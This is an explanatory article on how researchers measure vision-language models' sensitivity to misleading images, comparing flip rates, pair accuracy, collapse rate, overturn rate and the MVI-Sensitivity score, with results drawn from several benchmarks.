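# Measuring How Far Misleading Image Edits Change the Answers of Vision-Language Models

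## Vision-language models, misleading images and paired tests

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text, usually a question about the image, and responds in text. It can do well on ordinary photographs but make mistakes when something in the picture, such as a reflection, a look-alike object or an altered detail, suggests a false answer. Researchers measure this weakness by asking the same question about a normal and a misleading version of a picture and comparing the answers. Several formulas turn that comparison into a score, but they count different events and use different denominators, so two formulas can give opposite results about which of two models is more easily misled.

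### How a model answers a question about a picture

Most current vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a language model and a connector that links the two (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). The vision encoder typically cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. The connector converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question, the visual input and the answer so far, and uses these probabilities to choose the next token.

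The Qwen3-VL models from Alibaba are a typical case. According to Qwen (2025), the connector is a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token. The developers first trained only this connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar data, keeping the vision encoder and the language model frozen, and then trained all three parts together. The language model had therefore learned from a great deal of text before it received any images. It can base an answer on what it learned from that text, such as that bananas are yellow or that dogs have four legs, whether or not the picture supports the answer.

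### Accuracy and the chance level

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about an image. When answers are free-form, scoring has to allow for different wordings. VQA v2, a widely used dataset, has ten human answers to each question. As Vo explains, a model's answer earns a third of a point for each person who gave the same answer, up to one point.

Multiple-choice questions are simpler to score. A program checks whether the model chose the right option, and accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten.

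Accuracy above chance does not show that a model used the picture, because the wording of a question often gives the answer away. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that in the original VQA dataset, blindly answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. The problem persists in newer models. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of 2025 on the questions from six well-known benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with known answers) without the images or videos. On average the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Without access to any X-rays, it beat the leading vision-language models, and on average the radiologists, on held-out questions.

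The size of the effect depends on the questions. On MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test of college-level and professional subjects, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, measured an accuracy of 31.5% for Qwen3-VL-4B with images and about 24% without. Roughly two thirds of the model's margin over the 10% chance level therefore remained without the images. On the basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), by contrast, models answered 40–69% correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. The chance level is therefore a poor substitute for measuring a benchmark's no-image accuracy. That measurement takes some care, since Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy fell markedly when they told models that the image was missing and asked for a guess.

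### What makes an image misleading

An image is misleading when it contains a cue that suggests a wrong answer to the question. *MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such images, gives the example of stools that look like mushrooms. A model that relies on overall shape will call them mushrooms. A person may make the same mistake at first glance, then notice the setting and correct it. The cue misleads only for certain questions. Someone counting the objects, for example, gets the same number whether they take them for stools or mushrooms.

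Mirrors cause a different kind of error. A model may recognise a cup that is visible only as a reflection, but place it behind the glass. If the cup is also in direct view, the model may count two. *When Depth Lies* (2026) tests this with 1,011 images from 525 real scenes and 14,140 questions. Models misjudged whether an object was in direct view or only a reflection, and they failed to match reflections to the real objects. The images came with depth measurements, but mirrors distort these too.

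In both examples the picture still contains enough information for the right answer. Chen and colleagues checked this with four high-school and university students, who had five seconds per question and got about 98% right on the misleading images. The errors can also matter outside the laboratory. The same paper shows a vehicle that braked hard after its perception system mistook the picture on a billboard for real objects on the road.

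### Noise, hidden perturbations and misleading text

Models also fail for reasons that have little to do with misleading cues, and a test that mixes these up measures nothing in particular.

Noise, blur and similar distortions degrade an image without pointing to any specific wrong answer. Saxena and colleagues applied 49 kinds of distortion, most of them at three strengths, and measured how many percentage points each one reduced accuracy. How bad an image looked to a person was a weak guide to the size of the drop. On MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, a strong change in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild blur, like the view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered it by 10.3. This complicates research on misleading images, because inserting or removing a cue with editing software can leave small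 distortions that may themselves affect accuracy.

Adversarial perturbations are designed to cause a wrong answer, but through changes that people barely notice. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. An algorithm searches for tiny pixel changes, none larger than a fixed limit, that lower a trained image classifier's probability for the right class or raise it for a chosen wrong one. The classifier then labels an elephant as a clock, while a person sees an elephant with, at most, some irrelevant noise. Yet when participants chose which of two nearly identical copies of a picture looked more like a given class, their choices leaned slightly in the direction that the perturbation was meant to push the network. Still, unlike a perturbation, a reflection or a mushroom-shaped stool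 is plainly visible and has an ordinary meaning.

Some tests leave the image unchanged and make the false suggestion in text. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) selected 920 questions that all eleven of their models answered correctly, then sent each model a message arguing for a wrong option. For a photograph of a bird in flight, the message insisted that the bird was sitting. After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%, with individual models ranging from 16% to 85%. Since every model had already answered correctly from the same image, the errors come from how it weighs a user's claim against the image. A misleading image instead tests whether the model identifies the image's content correctly in the first place.

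### Why the images come in pairs

A low score on misleading images is hard to interpret by itself, because the questions might be difficult, the options badly worded, or the objects unfamiliar. Paired tests address this by asking the same question about a normal image and a misleading one that closely resembles it. Anything that makes the question hard then affects both images, so the difference between their scores depends more on the images themselves.

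Paired tests came before the interest in misleading images. Goyal and colleagues introduced them on a large scale to stop models from relying on common answers instead of the image. They showed workers an image, a question, its answer and 24 similar images, and asked them to pick one of the similar images for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer for both, so it must get at least one wrong. One model of the time, trained on the older unpaired data, answered correctly for both images in only 13.5% of pairs and gave identical answers in 59.9%.

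Chen and colleagues built their 624 pairs somewhat differently. Each pair has one question with four options, and at least one wrong option is included because it fits the misleading cue. About three quarters of the normal images are edited pictures, typically made by removing the cue. The right answer may be the same for both images or differ between them, which affects what a changed answer means and what pairing can detect. If the right answer stays the same, a model that answers without using the images gets both right or both wrong, so its accuracy does not drop and it would appear perfectly robust by that measure.

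### Four outcomes for each pair

On each pair, a model can be right on both images (a), only the normal one (b), only the misleading one (c), or neither (d). Here are invented results for two models on 100 pairs, so each count is also a percentage.

| Outcome | Normal image | Misleading image | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | right | right | 50 | 65 |
| b | right | wrong | 35 | 7 |
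| c | wrong | right | 5 | 3 |
| d | wrong | wrong | 10 | 25 |

Accuracy on the normal images, Acc_n, is the share of pairs in which the model answers correctly on the normal image, so Acc_n = a + b. Similarly, accuracy on the misleading images is Acc_m = a + c. Model X has Acc_n = 85% and Acc_m = 55%, while Model Y has 72% and 68%. Overall accuracy across all 200 images is the average of Acc_n and Acc_m, which is 70% for both models. But accuracy is 30 percentage points lower on the misleading images for X and 4 points lower for Y.

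Real results can look like this too. In the part of MVI-Bench where one object partly hides another, Qwen2-VL-72B scored 75.24% on normal images and 40.95% on misleading ones, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 60.95% and 55.23%. Both average 58.1%, but Qwen2-VL-72B lost 34 points and Gemini-2.5-Flash fewer than 6. Anyone choosing between them would want to know about this difference, although neither model is simply better, since Qwen2-VL-72B is ahead on normal images by about as much as it is behind on misleading ones.

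Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives (a + b) − (a + c) = b − c. The pairs in a cancel, as they should, but each pair in c also offsets one in b, which is a problem because an unexpected success on one pair doesn't make up for a failure on another. Chen and colleagues report that about 4% of cases fall in c, and they traced some of these to luck. In one case, the question was how many books there were. The normal image had one book, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered two. In the misleading image, the model mistook two overlapping books for one and a receipt for another, so it correctly answered two. When the researchers covered the receipt, the answer changed.

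Anyone who wants a single sensitivity score from such a table has to settle which change to measure, what to measure it relative to, and what caused it. Model X's accuracy fell by 30 points, but its answers switched between right and wrong on 40 pairs, and it may also have given two different wrong answers on some of the 10 pairs it got wrong twice. The 30-point drop is 30% of all pairs but 35% of X's normal accuracy, and the 35 pairs in b are 41% of those X got right to begin with. If a mild blur with no misleading cue can lower accuracy by 8 points, some of the 30-point drop may come from the editing itself rather than the misleading cue.

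## Counting changed answers pair by pair

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to count changed answers. A flip occurs when a model gives different answers for the two images in a pair, and the flip rate is the share of pairs with a flip. Computing it takes little work because it doesn't require the right answers, but for the same reason it doesn't show whether a flip is a mistake or a correct response to the edit. For example, if someone erases a dog from the corner of a beach photograph, the answer to "What colour is the surfboard?" should stay the same, but the answer to "How many dogs are there?" should go down by one.

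### Invariant and covariant edits

*Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019) tests models with invariant edits, which leave the right answer unchanged, and covariant edits, which change it in a known way. The researchers made both kinds by removing objects from photographs in VQA v2 and filling the gaps with a neural network. For the invariant edits, they removed an object that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, using a long list of synonyms so that "biker", for example, counted as a person. The object had to cover less than a tenth of the image and barely overlap anything the question was about. For the covariant edits, they removed one of the objects that the question asked the model to count. They kept only questions on which all ten human answers agreed.

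They tested three models of the time on about 108,000 invariant edits. One simply combined an image network with a text network, one used attention to give some parts of the image more weight than others, and one was modular, splitting each question into smaller tasks.

| Invariant edits | Simple | Attention | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 60.21% | 70.26% | 66.04% |
| Answers changed | 17.89% | 7.85% | 6.52% |
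| Right to wrong | 7.44% | 3.47% | 2.85% |
| Wrong to right | 6.93% | 2.79% | 2.55% |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 3.53% | 1.58% | 1.12% |

The attention model was the most accurate, but the modular one changed its answers least. Sorting the changed answers by direction also shows why a drop in accuracy can understate how many answers changed. The simple model changed more than one answer in six, but its accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point because the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out.

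Agarwal and colleagues found the changes from wrong to right especially revealing. In one picture, removing a pink umbrella led models to name the colour of a balloon correctly, presumably because they had been relying on the umbrella before. The researchers also calculated that if the removed object had played no part, a random change among the models' 3,000 possible answers would have been right in about 0.01% of cases, against the 6.9% observed. The umbrella example is better evidence than this calculation, which overstates the case because a model that has wrongly answered "no" to a yes-or-no question has only one plausible answer to change to.

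Some of the flips may also have been reasonable responses to bad edits. Three people checked 4,960 edited images on which at least one model had flipped. For 91% of these images, all three agreed that the original answer was still correct.

On the covariant edits, the researchers marked a model as inconsistent whenever its second answer was not exactly one lower than its first. All three models were inconsistent in 78–81% of cases. The researchers also called these cases flips, but in many of them the answer doesn't change. For example, a model that answers "two" both times, when the right answers are three and two, goes from wrong to right with the same answer. Wrong-to-right cases made up 21–25% of the total. Consistency can also improve without a gain in accuracy. After further training that included edited images, the simple model's inconsistency on counting fell from 84% to 60%, while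 its accuracy on the original images stayed at about 44%.

### A model that never changes its mind and one that guesses

Two hypothetical models take a test with four options per question and ignore the images. One always picks option B, while the other picks at random every time.

On invariant edits, the first model never changes its answer, so a flip count makes it look perfectly robust, although it gets only about a quarter of the questions right. The guesser flips on 75% of pairs, because its second pick matches its first only one time in four. A score based on accuracy loss, such as MVI-Sensitivity, would be zero for both, apart from chance variation.

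On covariant edits, the model that always picks B still never flips, which is now a complete failure. The guesser again flips on 75% of pairs, so it appears to respond to the edits. A model that answers correctly from the image would flip on none of the invariant pairs and all of the covariant ones, a difference of 100 percentage points. The always-B model and the guesser each flip at the same rate on both kinds of edit. A flip rate on one kind of edit therefore means little without the flip rate on the other, or some measure of whether the answers were right.

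### Pair accuracy and collapse rate

Pair accuracy is the simplest measure that takes correctness into account. It is the share of pairs in which the model answers correctly on both images, or a in the notation of the four outcomes. The 13.5% that Goyal and colleagues reported for an early model is a pair accuracy. The measure is strict, but it treats all failures alike. A model that repeats its old answer after a covariant edit gets the same score as one that changes its answer to a wrong count.

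Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed the collapse rate in *VisualFLIP* to separate these cases. It counts only pairs whose two images have different right answers and in which the model gets at least one image right. The collapse rate is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the same answer to both images. Here are six invented pairs for the question "How many cups are on the table?"

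| Pair | Right answers | Model's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, then 2 | 3, then 2 | both right |
| 2 | 1, then 2 | 1, then 2 | both right |
| 3 | 4, then 5 | 4, then 4 | one right, answer repeated |
| 4 | 2, then 3 | 3, then 3 | one right, answer repeated |
| 5 | 5, then 4 | 5, then 3 | one right, answer changed |
| 6 | 6, then 5 | 7, then 7 | both wrong |

Pair accuracy is 2 out of 6, or 33%. Five pairs have at least one right answer, and the model gives the same answer twice in two of them, so the collapse rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. The model also repeats its answer in pair 6, but that pair is left out because there is no evidence that the model can count these cups. Pair 5 lowers the collapse rate because the model changes its answer, even though the second answer is wrong. Pairs 3 and 4 show that it makes no difference which image of a pair is the original.

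The model that always picks B has a pair accuracy of 0% and a collapse rate of 100%. The guesser has 16 equally likely combinations of picks. Only one is right on both images, so the guesser's pair accuracy is 6%. Seven include at least one right answer, and in two of those seven the picks are identical, which gives a collapse rate of 29%. A model that ignores the images completely can therefore have a fairly low collapse rate, as long as its answers vary.

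### What VisualFLIP found

VisualFLIP has 687 pairs of pictures. The edit in each pair changes the number of objects, an attribute such as a colour or label, a position, or a rule such as the axis of a mirror. A program drew 515 of the pairs from 13 templates. It stores the contents of a picture as a list of facts, changes one fact, draws both versions and calculates both right answers with the same routine. Because it draws each picture from scratch, these pairs have no traces of editing.

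The other 172 pairs come from MathVision, a collection of maths problems with diagrams. Zhu and colleagues first replaced each picture with noise and dropped the questions where this barely changed the probabilities a model gave to the answer options. A model then listed the objects that mattered for each remaining question, and people corrected the list where necessary. An image generator then changed one detail in each picture, such as a label from 8 kg to 4 kg. The team inspected all pairs by hand and discarded those with blur, visible editing or an unclear answer. Independent annotators did not check the result, so there is no estimate of how many flawed pairs remain.

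In May 2026 they tested 24 models, sending the two images of each pair in separate conversations. The table shows seven of them. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's numbers and don't appear in the paper itself. Accuracy per image equals a + (b + c)/2, where a is pair accuracy, so the share of half-right pairs, b + c, is twice the difference between the two accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy per image | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate | Half-right pairs | Half-right pairs with a repeated answer |
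|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5% | 81.2% | 7.3% | 13% | about 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 78.6% | 5.8% | 12% | about 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 57.2% | 13.1% | 29% | about 39% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 2.9% | 26% | about 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 28.4% | 23.2% | 39% | about 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 46% | about 75% |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 23.3% | 50.6% | 47% | about 76% |

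Models that solve more pairs tend to have lower collapse rates, but exceptions are common. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B solved similar shares of pairs, but Qwen's collapse rate was twice as high. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest collapse rate of all 24 models. Its rate was half that of GPT-5.5, although it solved only about half as many pairs as GPT-5.5 did.

GPT-5.5 and Kimi reached their low rates in different ways. The collapse rate counts fully solved pairs in its denominator, so solving most pairs keeps the rate low. GPT-5.5 got few pairs half right, but it repeated its answer on almost half of those. Kimi got many more pairs half right but rarely repeated its answer on them. Its 7% rate is well below the guesser's one third, which is odd for a model that merely misreads pictures. Missing answers may partly explain this. Zhu and colleagues cut off responses after 4,096 tokens and counted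 an empty answer as neither right nor repeated, and they warn that this lowers the collapse rate of models that often hit the limit.

A low collapse rate on one type of question also does not mean that the questions are easy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B collapsed less on counting (45.2%) than on attributes (61.2%), but it solved only 3.4% of the counting pairs, compared with 12.8% of the attribute pairs. By the same calculation as above, it got both images wrong in about 71% of the counting pairs, and its collapse rate does not include those pairs.

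The collapse rate also depends on how conspicuous the edits are. On some templates, Zhu and colleagues changed one element of the picture, then several, making sure each time that the right answer changed. Collapse became less common as more elements changed, for both counting and spatial questions. A repeated answer may therefore sometimes mean that the model missed a small difference, and a benchmark with subtle edits will tend to produce higher collapse rates than one with obvious edits. Size mattered much less for the invariant edits in *Towards Causal VQA*. The simple model's answers went from right to wrong in about 7% of cases when the removed object covered less than 1% of the image, and in 8.7% when it covered 9–10%.

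In another test, ten of the models received both images in the same conversation, so they still had the first image and their first answer when they saw the second image. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 49.3% of pairs this way, down from 80.2% with separate conversations. After the edit, it repeated its first answer in 39.2% of the cases counted, compared with an original collapse rate of 6.8%. This comparison is rough because the two rates have different denominators, but pair accuracy means the same thing in both tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed (77.1% and 76.6%), and GPT-4o improved from 23.3% to 31.0%. Qwen3.6-Plus could clearly read most of these images, so many of its new errors must come from what was already in the conversation. Testers have to present the images to all models in the same way to compare them fairly.

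A model can also have low collapse because its answers are unstable in general. GPT-5-mini changed 81% of its answers when the edit changed the right answer, but it also changed 40% when the right answer stayed the same.

### Right answers that become wrong

The overturn rate, b/(a + b), is the share of the model's correct answers on original images that become wrong after the edit. It is 41% for the invented Model X, as given earlier, and 10% (7 out of 72) for Model Y. Pairs that go from wrong to right do not affect this rate, so lucky recoveries cannot cancel out failures. The share of initially wrong answers that become right, c/(c + d), is 5 out of 15 for X and 3 out of 28 for Y.

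Unlike the collapse rate, the overturn rate works for both invariant and covariant edits. But it treats lucky guesses on the original image the same as other right answers. The guessing model would overturn 75% of its right answers even without a misleading cue, so models that guess a lot will look more easily misled than they are.

Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, used this formula and called it the "misleading rate". (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is much the same kind of model as a vision-language model.) They tested twelve open models on nine existing datasets, and a single deceptive cue overturned 65.4% of the right answers. The cue was a sentence added to the question, stating that the true answer was one of the wrong options. The image was unchanged. In a second version, GPT-4o wrote subtler hints, such as a remark that blue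 buses are rare in cities for a question about a blue bus, but these were also text. The 65% is therefore comparable with the 48% that one message overturned in Zhang and colleagues' persuasion experiment, but it doesn't show how often a reflection or a look-alike object would mislead the same models.

Dang and colleagues also tried the reverse, naming the right option in questions the models had got wrong. This corrected 83.4% of the answers. Together, the two results suggest that the models often adopted whichever option the text named. A model that always did so would score 100% on both measures.

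The paper also reports an average of more than 86%, which needs more careful interpretation because it comes from a new benchmark of questions on which the hints had already misled at least six of the twelve models. With the blunt hints, the average overturn rate for 17 models was 45.9% on the easiest level and 86.8% on the hardest, which contains only questions that had misled all twelve. Choosing questions because models fail on them guarantees a high failure rate for those models, and probably for similar ones.

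The overturn rate is also easy to lower by training models to discount misleading hints, which hardly improves their ability to answer questions about images. After training on 2,000 examples with misleading hints, the open models overturned only about 7% of their right answers when given a blunt hint. Their accuracy on two other benchmarks rose by about one percentage point.

### Where the wrong answers land

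All these measures treat wrong answers alike, or at most check whether the model repeated one. But the wrong answers can hint at their cause. A model that miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog because the legs are hard to tell apart should sometimes say three or six, while a model that relies on what it knows about dogs should say four.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* with altered versions of well-known things. They gave mammals a fifth leg and birds a third, added a stripe to an Adidas logo, and changed the number of stars on flags, pieces on chessboards and rows on game boards. They also altered classic optical illusions so that the textbook answer was false, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern. They made the animals and logos with image generators, had people reject the poor images, and drew everything else with code.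 The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

Making such pictures is hard, partly because image generators share the biases of the models under test. When the team asked for an Audi with five rings, the generator often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that in a similar process, only 110 of 302 edited counting images passed the checks (36%), compared with 120 of 135 colour edits (89%). The rejected images included ambiguous and poor-quality pictures as well as ones that kept the familiar count.

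Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered all the control questions about the unaltered subjects. On the altered versions, their mean accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers were the familiar ones. That mean covers seven kinds of task, one of which is optical illusions, where the questions are yes-or-no and some images are unaltered originals. The models scored close to the 50% chance level on the illusions and averaged 11.4% on the other six kinds. Accuracy on animals was 2.1%, and 94% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs.

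That 94% is strong but not conclusive evidence that the models rely on familiar facts. The edit always added exactly one leg, so a model that overlooked one leg would also give the familiar number. The researchers invented the grid patterns, so no model could have learned them in advance, yet 56% of the wrong answers on the grids still fit the pattern of the surrounding cells. So a model can get the expected answer from the rest of the picture as well as from general knowledge.

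When a model gets the ordinary picture right and then gives the familiar answer to the altered one, the pair also counts as a collapse because the model has repeated its answer. But collapses can occur without a familiar answer. Most of the diagrams in VisualFLIP show invented arrangements with no usual version, so a model that repeats its answer on them may have missed the edit or relied on something else.

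Vo and colleagues then removed the backgrounds, for instance by cropping an animal picture to the part with the legs. Mean accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. They concluded that the background prompts models to give the familiar answer. But cropping also makes the legs the main thing in the picture, which should help a model that had trouble seeing them. Counting seems to have remained difficult, since familiar answers fell by about 41 percentage points but right answers rose by only 21. Roughly half of the decrease went to other wrong answers, so a lower share of familiar answers is not by itself a sign of better vision.

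The same study also gives a real example of stability without accuracy. Two of the models answered every question five times. On average, 93% of a model's answers to a question were the same, but only 18% of the answers were right. Repeating the questions and checking for agreement would therefore not have revealed the errors.

### Newer models

Later models do better, though unevenly. Vo and colleagues added GPT-5, which scored 30.7% and gave the familiar answer 57.4% of the time. It got 84.7% of the chess questions right but only 4.8% of those about animal legs. Grok 4 scored 17.7%, no better than several older models.

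In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) sorted answers into "correct", "familiar" and "other" across five areas, from counting to brain scans. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary images to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. However, the main prompts mentioned the familiar fact before asking the question, so these drops reflect both the altered image and the textual reminder. The "other" category is useful because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a change that makes a model less certain can reduce familiar answers without increasing correct ones.

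*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest recent results. It contains 554 image pairs covering 379 subjects, mostly with small counts. Its edits are more varied than a single extra leg, and include a giraffe with five heads and a gecko with one leg. The sixteen models tested included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from summer 2026. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but those figures are majority votes of 25 screened participants, which reduce the effect of individual mistakes.

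The models gave the familiar count for 39.1% of the altered images and some other wrong answer for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were familiar answers. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have been the familiar count a third of the time. Missing a single head cannot explain an answer of "one" for a giraffe with five heads, so this is better evidence that models fall back on what they know than the extra-leg results are.

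Accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to performance on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on the altered ones, well below the 64.6% of Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open model. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for these tests. Turning it on for four open models raised accuracy on the altered images by an average of 3.8 points, far too little to close the gap.

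The models gave the familiar count 64–67% of the time when the edit removed parts, compared with 22–36% when it added parts. Two benchmarks can therefore produce quite different shares of familiar answers just because one removes more parts than the other.

The effect of model size is less clear. In Vo and colleagues' tests, the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models gave familiar answers more often than the smaller one (67.9% against 52.6%), as did the larger of two Pixtral models. In CounterCount, larger models in most open families gave familiar answers less often, with Gemma-3 as the exception. The two studies used different models and images, so either result may hold only for the ones it tested.

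Alzahrani and colleagues also tried to hide the context without enlarging the parts. They blurred everything except the parts the model had to count, which raised accuracy on the altered images by 4.3 points and lowered the share of familiar answers by 4.8 points. The gain is much smaller than the 21 points from removing backgrounds. The comparison is imprecise because a sharp leg or feather still reveals the animal, but it suggests that part of the earlier gain came from making the details easier to see.

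## The MVI-Sensitivity score and its results

MVI-Sensitivity is the share of normal accuracy that a model loses when the images are misleading. It can be calculated from Acc_n and Acc_m alone, whereas an overturn rate or a collapse rate requires the results for every pair. Chen and colleagues introduced the score with MVI-Bench in November 2025 and presented both at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The score is useful for comparing different kinds of cue, but the formula doesn't support their interpretation that a score of almost 50% means misleading cues affect nearly half of a model's responses.

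### Six categories of cues

MVI-Bench sorts its cues into three levels. At the concept level, a model mistakes one thing for another. At the attribute level, it misjudges a property such as material. At the relationship level, it misreads how things are arranged or which parts belong together. Chen and colleagues left out images that combine levels, to study each level separately.

| Level | Category | Source of the error | Example | Pairs |
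|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Visual resemblance | An object looks like a different kind of object | Stools that look like mushrooms | 105 |
| Concept | Representation confusion | A flat picture passes for the real thing | A dog on a poster counted as a dog | 107 |
| Attribute | Material confusion | A surface looks like another material | Plastic with a wood-grain finish | 103 |
| Relationship | Mirror reflection | A reflection passes for an object | A cup and its reflection counted as two cups | 104 |
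| Relationship | Occlusion confusion | One object hides part of another | Two overlapping books taken for one | 105 |
| Relationship | Visual illusion | Layout, lighting or viewpoint gives a false impression | A nearby person who seems to stand on a distant roof | 100 |

The examples of the stools and the books come from the paper, and the others are invented. The numbers of pairs follow from the paper's accuracies (for instance, 89.52% is 94 out of 105).

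The right answer can differ within a pair, as it does for the overlapping books. Accuracy does not distinguish a model that misses the difference between the images in such a pair from one that is misled by the cue, because both get one of the images wrong.

### How the team made and checked the pairs

Three trained annotators, each with at least a bachelor's degree, collected the images and wrote the questions. About 81% of the misleading images are real pictures from social media. The other 19% come from Seedream, an image generator, which the team used for cues that are rare in real photographs or appear only in poor ones. None of the misleading images are edited, while about three quarters of the normal ones are, so any traces of editing are in the normal image of a pair.

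Other annotators checked every item's category, question wording and correct answer. They disagreed on about 5% of items, and the team discarded those that discussion didn't resolve. On a random sample of 200 items, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The answers are therefore probably reliable, but annotators can agree on them even when the two images differ in more than the cue.

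The team used CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, to measure how similar the two images in each pair were. The lists were very similar in all six categories. This confirms that the images look alike overall, though a small unintended difference would hardly affect the comparison. The final set has 1,248 items, after the team removed some that were easy for two small models.

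Chen and colleagues turned off random variation in the models' wording as far as possible. They also shuffled the four options before every question, because models tend to prefer certain letters. The order could therefore differ between the two images of a pair, so some changes between right and wrong answers may come from the shuffling rather than the image.

### The formula and a worked example

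The definition is:

MVI-Sensitivity = |Acc_n − Acc_m| / Acc_n

In the illusion category, GPT-5 Chat got 90 of the 100 normal images right and 61 of the misleading ones. Dividing the 29-point difference by 90 gives a score of 32.2%. A score of 0% means the two accuracies are equal, and 100% means the model got no misleading image right.

### Results for 18 models

The paper gives each model's overall accuracy on misleading images but not on normal ones, so the Acc_n column below is calculated from the category results.

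| Model | Acc_n | Acc_m | MVI-Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 82.9% | 63.8% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 62.5% | 25.6% (22.0% in the paper) |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 53.4% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5% | 52.1% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84.9% | 58.2% | 31.5% |
| InternVL3-78B | 84.1% | 56.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.6% | 57.2% | 32.4% |
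| InternVL3-8B | 80.4% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| SAIL-VL2-8B | 82.4% | 49.2% | 40.3% |
| SAIL-VL2-2B | 81.9% | 48.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.5% | 47.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.9% | 46.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 75.5% | 41.5% | 45.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.5% | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 75.6% | 39.6% | 47.7% |
| Molmo-7B | 73.4% | 37.7% | 48.7% |

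The paper's score of 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably a mistake. Calculating the score from the paper's category results gives 25.6%, and the same calculation matches the published scores of the other 17 models to within half a percentage point. GPT-5 Chat, rather than Gemini 2.5 Pro, is therefore probably in second place.

GPT-5 Chat did better than GPT-4.1 on both normal and misleading images, yet its MVI-Sensitivity is worse. It was ahead by 3.5 points on normal images but by only one point on misleading ones, so its score fell more. Reading the ranking as a list of which models do best on misleading images would therefore put these two in the wrong order.

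Chen and colleagues conclude that open models are more easily misled than proprietary ones. This is true on average. The mean score was about 41% for the twelve open models and 28% for the six proprietary ones. The open models did slightly better on the normal images (81% against 78%), so the gap comes entirely from the misleading images. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored worse than six of the open models, including one with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

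GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Molmo-7B are easier to compare because all three got about 73% of the normal images right. On the misleading images, GPT-4o got 53% right, Claude 42% and Molmo 38%. These three models rank in the same order however the drop in accuracy is expressed.

### Which cues mislead models most

The averages below give each of the 18 models equal weight and are calculated from the paper's scores.

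| Category | Average MVI-Sensitivity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation confusion | 26% | 8.0% (GPT-4.1) | 66.7% (Molmo-7B) |
| Visual resemblance | 30% | 15.4% (GPT-4.1) | 52.3% (InternVL3-2B) |
| Material confusion | 34% | 18.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 46.3% (Molmo-7B) |
| Occlusion confusion | 38% | 9.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 59.0% (Qwen2.5-VL-32B) |
| Visual illusion | 39% | 27.6% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | 50.6% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
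| Mirror reflection | 52% | 18.0% (GPT-5 Chat) | 73.9% (LLaVA-OneVision-7B) |

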